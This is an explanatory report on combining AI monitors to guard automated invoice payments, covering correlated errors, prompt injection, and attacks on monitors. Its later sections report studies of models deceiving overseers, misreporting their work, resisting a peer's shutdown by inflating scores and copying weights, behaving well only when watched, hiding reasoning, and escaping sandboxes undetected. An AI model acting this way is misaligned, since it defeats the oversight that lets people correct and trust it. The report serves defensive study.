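A system that blocks on any single objection can raise many false alarms. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well AI models spot made-up citations in scientific papers. Without access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the made-up citations and wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine ones. When it could search three databases, it tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found no match. It then caught 97% of the made-up citations but wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones.

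The figures in the table hold only if the monitors' errors are independent. If the three monitors always erred on the same invoices, every rule would miss 10% and block 2%, the same as one monitor. Real monitors fall between these two cases, and under unanimity each extra monitor adds less than the one before. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains this as a survivorship effect, in which the errors that get past the first checks are mostly those that are hard for all the checkers to catch.

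For example, suppose that 90 of every 100 bad invoices are ordinary and each monitor misses 2% of them, while the other 10 are hard and each monitor misses 80%. One monitor lets through about 10 of the 100. Requiring a second monitor's approval reduces this to about 6, and requiring a third's reduces it to about 5. If the monitors' errors were independent, the three together would let through only one bad invoice in a thousand. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a simulation of four checkers with separate blind spots, any of which could reject an answer. Together, the checkers cut the effective blind-spot rate from 76% to 40%, at four times the cost of one checker.

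Monitors can also return scores, which the gateway averages and compares with a threshold. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of faults in 2,904 records of coding agents' work, on a scale of 1 to 10. Averaging different models worked better than asking one model several times, because repetition cancels a model's random variation but not its bias.

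Combining models gave only small gains over the best single model. Claude Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These figures are optimistic because Apollo Research chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them. The reference scores also came from AI models, so they may share some of the judges' biases.

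Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share. In one example, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production process, making changes that were hard to reverse. The reference score for this case was 8. Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and GPT-5.5 a 7, for an average of 6. None of the seven models in the example scored it above 7, so no average of their scores could have reached 8.

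An average is also vulnerable to a single badly wrong score. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can shift an averaged score without limit, and proposes a more robust kind of average. A scale of 1 to 10 limits the shift, but it can still decide the outcome. If two monitors rate a fraudulent invoice 9 for suspicion and an attacker has fooled the third into rating it 1, the average is 6.3. A company that blocks invoices that score 7 or higher would pay this one, although the median score is 9.

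### How many votes nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The error correlation, ρ, averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges.

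A formula from survey statistics converts this average into an effective number of votes. If n judges all have the same error variance, σ², and the same correlation with one another, the variance of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n−1)ρ)

For independent judges ρ is 0, which leaves σ²/n. Correlated judges are therefore as good as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

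Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent judges. The "two votes" in Kohli's title is a rounded figure from four such tests. Two more sets of language questions gave 2.35 and 2.48. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440 and the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.44, this limit is about 2.3, no matter how many monitors a company runs. In Kohli's main test, five judges had an average effective number of 1.96, and going from five judges to nine raised it by only 0.22. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a similar result for error rates. In its mathematical model, if every pair of models has the same positive correlation, even the best way of combining them leaves an error rate above zero,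 however many models are used.

In the main test, the nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In the other three tests, the best judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though a company would need the right answers to find out which judge is best. When all nine judges agreed in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

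Giving the better judges more weight barely helped. The stable methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that a weighted majority vote is the best rule when judges err independently, but may not be when their errors depend on each other.

A company's own monitors may be worth more or fewer than two votes. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and the judges disagreed with the human majority on roughly 30% of them, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions would be worth about four to six votes.

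The formula also applies to averages and, roughly, to majority votes. Under unanimity, the result depends on how often every monitor misses the same bad invoice, which the company can count directly in its trial.

### Three monitors on one document, then on three

Correlation on ordinary questions doesn't capture a more serious problem, which is that every monitor may read the same false document. In the original invoice example, the working agent copies the contractor's account number from the emailed invoice. Suppose a fraudster forges that email with a different account number. Three strong models compare the proposed payment with the email, see that the numbers match, and approve it. Requiring all three to agree doesn't prevent this, and neither would adding a fourth model that checks the same email.

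Now suppose one monitor reads the invoice, another reads the supplier register, and the third reads the supplier's online portal. The forged email still misleads the monitor that reads it, but the other two find a different account number and refuse to approve the payment. Their refusals block the payment whether approval requires a majority or a unanimous vote.

The two rules differ when a payment is legitimate but one record is wrong. If the contractor has changed banks and only the register is out of date, unanimity blocks the payment. A majority vote allows it, because the invoice and the portal agree.

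He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure this by the fewest faults that could mislead enough reviewers to get a bad action approved. That number is 1 when all the models read the same email, however many models there are, and 2 when three monitors have separate records and two must approve. He and Yu also prove that adding reviewers never raises the number if the required number of approvals stays the same. If the company adds two monitors to its three and still requires two approvals, any pair that could have approved a fraud before still can.

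These mathematical results assume that somebody has correctly worked out which sources depend on one another, which is hard to do. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 software packages, of which 16% seemed to have three separate confirmations of where their code came from. Two of the three always depended on GitHub, a site that stores code, so no package really had more than two independent ones. The paper also examined 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions and found that about three quarters had only one authority behind their listing.

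Neither set contains payment records, but an accounts department can have the same problem. If a clerk updates the supplier register from suppliers' emails, a forged email can corrupt both the register and the invoice, which the company had wrongly treated as separate sources.

### Zanolini's twelve monitors

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) used simulated payments to test which monitors an attacker can fool at the same time. There were twelve monitors, one for each pairing of four small open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral) with three sources (the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's portal). Each monitor received the user's request, the proposed payment, the agent's written justification and its one source, and then approved or refused the payment. A payment was good if the payee, account, amount and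 reference were all correct.

The attacks falsified a source or planted a misleading note in either a source or the agent's justification. Only the four monitors that read a source were exposed to changes to it, while all twelve read the justification. The goal of each attack was either to get a fraud paid or to get a correct payment blocked. Zanolini counted a monitor as fooled by an attack if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments in that test.

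Zanolini ran two main rounds and fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before each. The pilot, with 2,200 test cases, applied a theory from distributed computing, which studies systems made of many parts that can fail. The theory starts from a list of groups of parts, where the parts in each group may fail together. If two groups on the list together cover the whole system, no approval rule can avoid every error. In the pilot, two groups together covered all twelve monitors. The hypothesis failed, and Zanolini did not run the larger study planned under it.

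But the groups differed by type of error. The attacks that got frauds approved fooled only monitors that read the same source. The largest groups that refused good payments had 8 to 10 monitors, spread over all three sources. The two groups that together covered the pool both refused good payments, so neither could have got a fraud paid. Zanolini therefore wrote new hypotheses that treated wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, and tested them on 6,560 new cases with stronger attacks. The pattern for approvals held again. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, any monitors that wrongly approved all read the same source.

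### Why wrong refusals spread further

A monitor in this study approves a payment when the details match the source it checks. To get a fraud past it, an attacker usually has to tamper with that source, which affects only the monitors that read it. Every monitor reads the justification, but a note there almost never persuaded one to approve details that didn't match. In the pilot, this happened once in 4,320 verdicts. In the second round, the most effective notes of this kind got their target monitor to approve only 8.3% of the frauds used to develop them.

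Refusals are easier to cause. A note that casts doubt on the supplier can lead a susceptible model to refuse even though every detail matches, whichever source the model reads. The second round included 38 notes aimed at particular models. All 38 made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments they targeted, while 17 had this effect on Qwen, 9 on Llama and none on Gemma, the smallest of the four.

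When Zanolini hid the agent's justification from the monitors, no note led any model to refuse more than 7% of correct payments. Removing the agent's explanations, as Anthropic does to prevent wrong approvals, may therefore also prevent needless refusals.

How well the monitors resist approving fraud may depend on their instructions. Before running any attacks, Zanolini found that Llama approved some obvious frauds, and rewrote the instructions to require a comparison of each field. If a company gave its monitors vaguer instructions, they might be easier to persuade to approve a fraudulent payment.

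### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini's rule is to pay if the monitors that approve have together read at least two different sources, no matter how many others refuse.

Counting votes works badly here because the two kinds of attack need different thresholds. A false invoice can mislead all four monitors that read it, so a safe vote must require at least five approvals. But a planted note can cause 8 to 10 monitors to refuse, leaving only two to four to approve a good payment. The two-source rule needs only two approvals, based on different records. It still stops the fraud because the four misled monitors all read the same record.

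In the second round, the rules performed as follows on attacks that Zanolini had not used to tune them:

| Rule | Frauds paid | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0% | 57% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99% |

The best counting rule was the weighted vote, which gives more weight to monitors that made fewer errors in training. Most of the correct payments in this test were under attack, so a company's everyday false-alarm rate would probably be lower.

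The advantage over the weighted vote was smaller when the test attacks targeted a model family left out of the tuning. It ranged from 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points, and in three of four such tests it was below the 5 points that Zanolini had set as the minimum worthwhile difference.

The two-source rule also gives little protection against chance errors. If a false record misleads the monitors that read it and one other monitor errs by chance, the fraudulent payment goes through, which accounts for the 0.1%. Requiring, for every source, two approvals from monitors that don't read it removed these cases but blocked 13% of correct payments.

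### The note that no rule could handle

The second round included a worst-case test, and the twelve monitors failed it. The test asks whether, for every pair of attacks, at least one monitor withstands both. Let A be the monitors that one attack can fool into approving a bad payment, R the monitors that another can fool into refusing a good one, and M all the monitors. A rule can be right under every measured attack only if

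A ∪ R ≠ M

for every choice of A and R. One note, developed against Gemma, fooled ten of the twelve monitors into refusing. The two that remained were the Qwen and Gemma monitors that read the invoice. The two-source rule blocks the payment, since both approvals rest on the same document.

No other rule for combining those twelve monitors' verdicts could solve this. If only those two monitors approve, the payment may be good and the note may have misled the other ten, or the payment may be a fraud with a forged invoice that the other ten correctly refused. The gateway receives the same verdicts in both cases, so any rule that approves the good payment also approves the fraudulent one. Zanolini reports the worst-case result for the twelve language models as negative under the criteria fixed in advance.

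Zanolini had also planned a second pool with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment with the company's supplier record. A planted note doesn't affect the rule engine, so it still approved the payment under the attack that had defeated the other twelve monitors. The payment then had approvals from two sources, so it went through. With the rule engine included, the condition held for all the attacks in the main test. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments in this pool, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

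However, including one rule engine isn't always enough. Suppose the invoice company uses one language model to check the invoice, another to check the portal, and a rule engine to check the supplier register. If a note persuades both models to reject a good payment, only the rule engine approves it. If the register is falsified, again only the rule engine approves, but the payment is bad. The votes are the same in both cases, so the gateway again can't tell them apart.

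With one language model and two rule engines reading separate records, a note can remove only one approval from a good payment, and a false record can add only one to a bad payment, so the two-source rule gives the right result for both. If an attacker might falsify a record and persuade every model at the same time, the company would need three rule engines reading three records. Zanolini concedes that if every source were a structured record, three rule engines could do the whole task without AI.

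### The same attacks on stronger models

Zanolini later replayed a sample of the pilot's cases on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. These runs were not part of the plans fixed in advance. False records again misled only the monitors that read them. Planted notes had no effect on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, apart from one wrong refusal by Argon. When notes in the justification targeted correct payments, DeepSeek refused 45% of them. It was about as easy to mislead as Qwen, although it is far larger than the four small models.

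Most of these notes were written to fool small models, so Zanolini also spent about $76 developing attacks against Opus. When DeepSeek wrote the notes, none of the 640 verdicts was wrong. When a small Llama model wrote them, Opus wrongly refused 11 payments, all because the Llama model's reply declining to write a note had accidentally ended up in the invoice email. In a follow-up test, Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the email contained this line, which it took as a sign of tampering. It refused none when the line was neutral, and Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none with either line.

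For models that resist planted notes, the two-source rule has no clear advantage over a vote. When Opus and Astra each read all three sources, a majority vote, the weighted votes and the two-source rule made no errors in the test. Unanimity blocked 31% of correct payments because one false record was enough to make the monitors reading it refuse. A company that uses such models therefore gets most of the benefit from giving its monitors different records, and can choose the simplest of the error-free rules. With three DeepSeek monitors, the two-source rule and a majority vote both blocked 35% of correct payments.

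### What the invoice company can take from this

Zanolini's study has a single author and covers one artificial payment task, with three records that were independent by design. Zanolini expects the results to carry over to actions that a monitor can check against records, such as refunds, changes of bank details and requests for access. They are less likely to apply to questions of judgement, where two good monitors may disagree.

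The zeros cover only the attacks in the study, and a better-funded attacker might find others that work. The two-source rule also fails if someone falsifies two records. No combination of these monitors would stop a payment that a dishonest employee has properly entered, because the payment would match every record.

Pandey and colleagues found some independent support for this in a different payment test. Each payment had five sources, and in 54 of 80 cases one source contained a planted instruction. When a model read all five together, the agent made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks with four of the five models tested, while Claude Opus 4.8 resisted every attack. When the model read each source separately and a fixed rule required at least four to agree, the agent made no fraudulent payments and held back at most 4% of the legitimate ones. This suggests that companies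 should be wary of giving one monitor all the documents at once, because a planted instruction in one can affect how the monitor reads the others.

They also use a different check for each part of the payment. Several sources must agree on the payee, the amount must stay within what the buyer authorised, and the account must be held in the payee's name at the bank and appear on a list of approved accounts. The account gets its own check because often only one source contains it.

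The invoice company needs a similar division. The two-source rule should cover only facts that several records contain, such as the supplier's identity and the agreed price. If it covered the whole payment, the rule engines checking the supplier register and the order could outvote the language model checking the invoice, even when the model had correctly flagged that nobody ordered the "additional deep clean". The account number still comes from the register alone, so its safety depends on the phone call that staff make before changing it.

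If the language model flags an invoice because nobody appears to have ordered the work, the invoice should go to a clerk, whatever the rule engines find. A second language model could check staff emails, which the first doesn't read, for evidence that someone ordered the work, but this would add one more review per invoice.

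## How a monitor can be misled, and what protects it

Separate records and a second monitor protect a company against chance errors and a single forged document. But a monitor may also follow instructions written by a fraudster, accept a wrong explanation from the working agent, or judge that agent too leniently. Training can also change an agent so that the same monitor catches less. Researchers have measured some of these failures well and others only in simulations. Several of the common defences are sensible, but nobody has published figures on how well they work.

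### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but nothing guarantees that a model will treat a sentence in an invoice as information rather than a command. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, planting an instruction in material the model will read and hoping the model will obey it as if the user had given it. Monitors are natural targets because much of what they read comes from strangers.

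In a case study from a Government of Canada guide, a monitoring agent obeys hidden instructions and exposes sensitive information. The case illustrates a common pattern, and the guide doesn't tie it to a particular department or incident. In the version that goes well, staff design the agent to treat everything it reads as untrusted, and they try to mislead it before they deploy it. The agent has read-only access and can take only a few actions, such as adding a tag, creating an alert or sending a document for review. It can't share anything externally by default. It scans only approved sources, and software first reduces the documents to plain text without links, scripts or macros. If the agent behaves unusually, the run pauses until somebody has reviewed it.

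The limits on what the agent can do are the most reliable of these measures, because they hold even when the attacker has fooled the model completely. Telling the agent to ignore embedded instructions relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool. Converting input to plain text removes malicious code but not planted instructions, which are plain text already. A list of approved sources keeps out strangers, but not a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's email account.

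Those limits would do less for the invoice monitor. The agent in Canada's case study caused harm by sharing information it never needed to share. The invoice monitor's powers are also limited, but an "allow" is enough to release money. If the supplier's description contains a line telling reviewers to approve the deep clean, and the monitor obeys, it stays within its permissions. The gateway's rules have to limit the loss, by restricting payment to registered suppliers and sending anything over $10,000 to a person. A dishonest supplier could still get a few thousand dollars for cleaning that nobody ordered.

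Canada gives no figures for how well its measures work. The best-measured defences come from the payment experiments. Pandey and colleagues tested reading each source separately, and Zanolini's later runs suggest that using a strong model also helps.

### A wrong explanation that sounds right

An agent can mislead its monitor even when there is no attacker. It might propose paying for the deep clean and add, "The site manager confirmed this by phone." A filter for planted instructions would ignore this sentence because it doesn't instruct the monitor to do anything. The monitor has no record of the call, and its only source is the agent whose work it is checking. The agent may not intend to deceive, since language models sometimes give bad reasons for what they do.

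A security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, shows how bad those reasons can be. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

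Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that such justifications could make monitoring harder. They studied the agent and didn't test whether its justifications would mislead a monitor, so the size of the risk is unknown. A monitor that reads "these accounts are part of the test" would need another way to check whether that is true.

The simplest defence is to remove the explanation, which measurably helped in both Anthropic's and Zanolini's tests.

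Removing the explanation doesn't help if the agent can edit the records that the monitor reads instead. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. The founder had paid himself $35,000, and the agent had already told investors, on his instructions, that there was $180,000 to distribute. He then asked it to remove the line about his payment from a spreadsheet. The agent replaced the line with a generic reserve, and the file then added up to $180,000. A monitor that compared the spreadsheet with the notice to investors after this change would have found no discrepancy. The invoice company therefore has to prevent the working agent from writing to the supplier register or the order file.

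Another option is to question the agent. In a second simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undid part of an experiment it had objected to and reported the run as a success. It admitted this only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary left out any changes. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* tested questioning more systematically and found that models became easier to monitor when the monitor saw the reasoning they wrote while answering follow-up questions.

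The agent's answers, like its reasoning, should only be able to count against a payment. The monitor could ask who ordered the deep clean and where the message is. If the agent names a message, the gateway fetches it from the mail server. If no such message exists, the invoice goes to a clerk, however good the rest of the answer sounds.

### When the monitor protects the agent

A monitor might also notice a fault and pass the agent anyway. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on tasks where following the instructions would lead to another model being shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other model, although nobody had asked them to. The researchers call this "peer-preservation", a term that describes only the models' behavior and doesn't imply that they feel loyalty.

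A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the experiments in detail. In one, a fictional company called OpenBrain asks an agent to mark 20 answers by a second agent. Under company policy, any agent scoring below 80% will be shut down, and the second agent's true score is below that. The first agent also reads a summary of earlier games that tested whether the two could trust each other. Depending on the version, the summary gives the second agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers check whether the first agent inflates the marks.

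Other versions give the agent more ways to interfere. It may have access to a setting that turns off the shutdown rule, or have to clear a server that holds the second agent's weights, the files that make up the model. In one version, the company tells the agent either that people will review its decisions or that nobody will. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models appeared to grade accurately when they thought humans were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was.

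Protection rates reached 99% in some conditions, and were higher when the second agent had been cooperative. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) cites some results for individual models. With a trusted peer, Gemini 3 Pro turned off the shutdown rule in up to 95% of trials and copied the weights to another server in up to 97%. GPT 5.2 misreported scores and tampered with the shutdown rule at moderate rates whatever the relationship, but didn't copy weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical.

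These headline rates overstate the danger to the invoice company. Gemini 3 Pro's highest rates were for changing settings and moving files, which a monitor that can only return a verdict can't do. Raising the marks is the behaviour that matters for a monitor. An open refusal like Haiku's is less of a problem, because a gateway that fails closed would hold the payment.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team ran Gemini 3 Flash again, they couldn't reproduce their own figures either, possibly because Google had changed the model since.

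The replication also tested whether models protect only other AIs. It replaced the second agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, changing nothing else, and found no significant difference across four models. The models seem to be lenient towards a colleague who faces a severe penalty, whether human or AI. This makes it less plausible that AIs are secretly colluding, but a lenient monitor still passes bad work.

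More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 3 Flash protected the other agent more often when it reasoned for longer, whereas GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, did so less often. This is a reason not to assume that the high-effort setting, which helped in reviews of code, also makes a monitor more impartial. The written reasoning was at least revealing. In 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning showed that it had noticed the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead. (A small AI model did this classification, and the researchers checked only some of its work.)

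The follow-up reproduced the effect in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two coding tools that developers use for actual work, so it isn't just a product of the researchers' test software. But the agent in the experiment can identify the agent it is judging, has a history with it, and has read that a low score means shutdown. The invoice monitor judges one payment at a time and needs none of this information. The experiments are much closer to evaluating an agent before launch, a job for which IMDA suggests using language models. The OpenBrain scenario is also very similar to a company asking a model to decide whether an older agent should stay in service.

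In another simulated example, Lynch and colleagues found models that deliberately mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Labelling transcripts is close to what a monitor does. Lynch and colleagues warn that their rates are only rough estimates, because they were searching for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

Dietrich proposes hiding the agent's identity as a defence. He works on TRUST, a system in which three AI models assess a political statement and a supervisor model combines their scores. The supervisor currently sees a label such as "Critical Advocate (gemini-2.5-flash)". Dietrich would shorten this to "Critical Advocate" and keep the model's name in a log that the supervisor doesn't read. This would take little work, but he hasn't tested it. It may not be enough, because the models in the replication were just as lenient towards humans.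 Withholding the relationship and the consequences should matter more. Potter and colleagues' results give this some indirect support, since their models protected uncooperative peers less often, though they still sometimes did so.

A monitor that coordinated with the agent would be a more serious problem, but there is very little evidence of this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used their message board to help one another with unauthorised actions, but none of them was a monitor.

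The invoice company can make it difficult for the monitor and the agent to coordinate by preventing direct contact between them. The gateway already passes fixed fields to the monitor. It could also replace the monitor's written reasons with one of a few standard codes, such as "no matching order", but a short code would give the agent less help in correcting an honest mistake. This defence is also based on reasoning, and nobody has measured how much it would reduce the risk.

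### Training that teaches an agent to hide

The agent can also change while the monitor stays the same. Gradient Institute's warning about rewarding an agent for satisfying a judge also applies to monitors, because the agent gets the same reward whether it behaves better or just avoids detection. If the monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, the agent may be able to avoid detection just by leaving out the part that would be flagged.

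*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites two studies, by Baker and colleagues and by Skaf and colleagues, which support the concern that training against what a model writes can teach it to hide its reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), citing Anthropic, mentions a case in which training put pressure on a model's reasoning and could have made that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

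The replication of the shutdown experiments contains a small hint of the same problem. It tested the open model OLMo-3-7B at three stages of training. The combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A company that measured only the copying would have concluded that training had mostly solved the problem. However, nobody had trained this model against a monitor, and one small model doesn't establish a pattern.

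Gradient Institute's proposal to keep monitors' scores out of training follows from the mechanism, but nobody seems to have measured how much monitoring ability it preserves over several generations of models. It also doesn't completely remove the pressure towards hidden misbehaviour. If a developer trains five versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest flags, the developer may have picked the version that hides its misbehaviour best.

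A company that rents its models can't see how the developer trained them. *Transparency Disclosures* argues that developers should regularly publish a few indicators of how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. Independent evaluators could then track changes over time, and developers would have more reason to keep the reasoning easy to monitor. The company could at least tell whether a new version of the working agent is harder to monitor than the old one.

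### What written reasoning still reveals

Reasoning can become less informative even if nobody penalises it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes between whether a monitor can find signs of trouble in an agent's reasoning and whether that reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. For example, an agent might write that it approved an invoice because the amount matched the order, when the urgent tone of the email had actually made the difference. Current evidence doesn't establish that these written accounts are accurate.

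Many companies don't receive the full text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI provides only summaries of its reasoning models' reasoning and that Google's API returns an encoded signature, while Anthropic can return the raw reasoning.

The most thorough measurements come from UK AISI, which tests models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. UK AISI has since tracked the change in its tests and published the results on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical paper behind it,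 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

One of these properties is the need to write things down. If a model can solve a hard problem only by writing out the steps, the monitor can read them. UK AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out the steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model had managed only six-minute problems, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately tested a wider range of tasks and estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Its researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

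UK AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often they omit things in normal use.

In another experiment, models had to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model in the test, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. The developer's safeguards were switched off.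 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The models also often suspected that they were being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. Such a suspicion is reasonable and doesn't prove that a model behaves differently because of it. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity. It found that awareness of a test seemed to influence a real choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so it isn't clear whether the model behaves better or worse outside a test.

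OpenAI researchers found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A company could avoid mentioning the monitor, but the agent would find out the first time the monitor refused an action.

### Short decisions are the hardest to read

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support UK AISI's findings. Forkast reports that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers told the models to evade a monitor that read only their reasoning, the monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's misbehaviour, but nearly all of its predecessor's. Astra also scored worse on OpenAI's standard tests, which check how much incriminating information the reasoning contains.

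OpenAI says the evidence that Astra can evade these monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that the risk of evasion may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, is less reassured. The Stack reports that he wrote on X that reasoning monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now".

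The qualification about short tasks applies to the invoice company, because matching a bill to an order takes a strong model very little reasoning. The agent could make the wrong decision without writing anything suspicious. A monitor that searches the agent's reasoning would be more useful for a job that takes hours, such as reconciling a year of accounts.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) helps explain what the company can and can't fix. An agent may leave the relevant information out of its reasoning, include it in a form that nobody else can understand, or state it clearly to a monitor that still gets the answer wrong. A better monitor can solve the last problem and perhaps some of the second, but it can't find information that isn't there, and only the developer can change what the agent's reasoning includes.

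The researchers tried to do so by training models to be easier to monitor. The training worked in several settings, including with models whose reasoning had already become less informative. This need not conflict with Gradient Institute's advice if the training rewards reasoning that reveals what the model will do rather than reasoning that looks harmless. The researchers don't yet know how well the improvement holds up after further training or when a model is trying to evade the monitor.

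UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered it. If a model could do the same without writing down its plan, its actions would be the only evidence, so OpenAI's separate log would matter even more.

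## Setting alarm thresholds and organising human review

A monitor can be right about 99.5% of actions and still raise far more alarms than anyone can review. This happens when harmful actions are rare, because even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across a huge number of harmless actions. Reviewers also get tired, and experiments suggest that they check the actions a monitor flags more carefully than the actions it clears.

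### How an accurate monitor swamps its reviewers

Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That gives 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 is real. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, the company needs about 255 hours of review a day, or 32 people working eight hours each without breaks.

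Halving the false-alarm rate would save about 125 hours of review a day. Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly change the workload, because a monitor that caught all 100 would still raise the 5,000 false alarms.

The company could send every alarm to a second monitor before a person sees it. Suppose the second monitor keeps 95% of the true alarms. The workload then depends on how many of the false ones it keeps:

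| Set-up | True alarms | False alarms | Review per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 95 | 5,000 | 255 hours | 2% |
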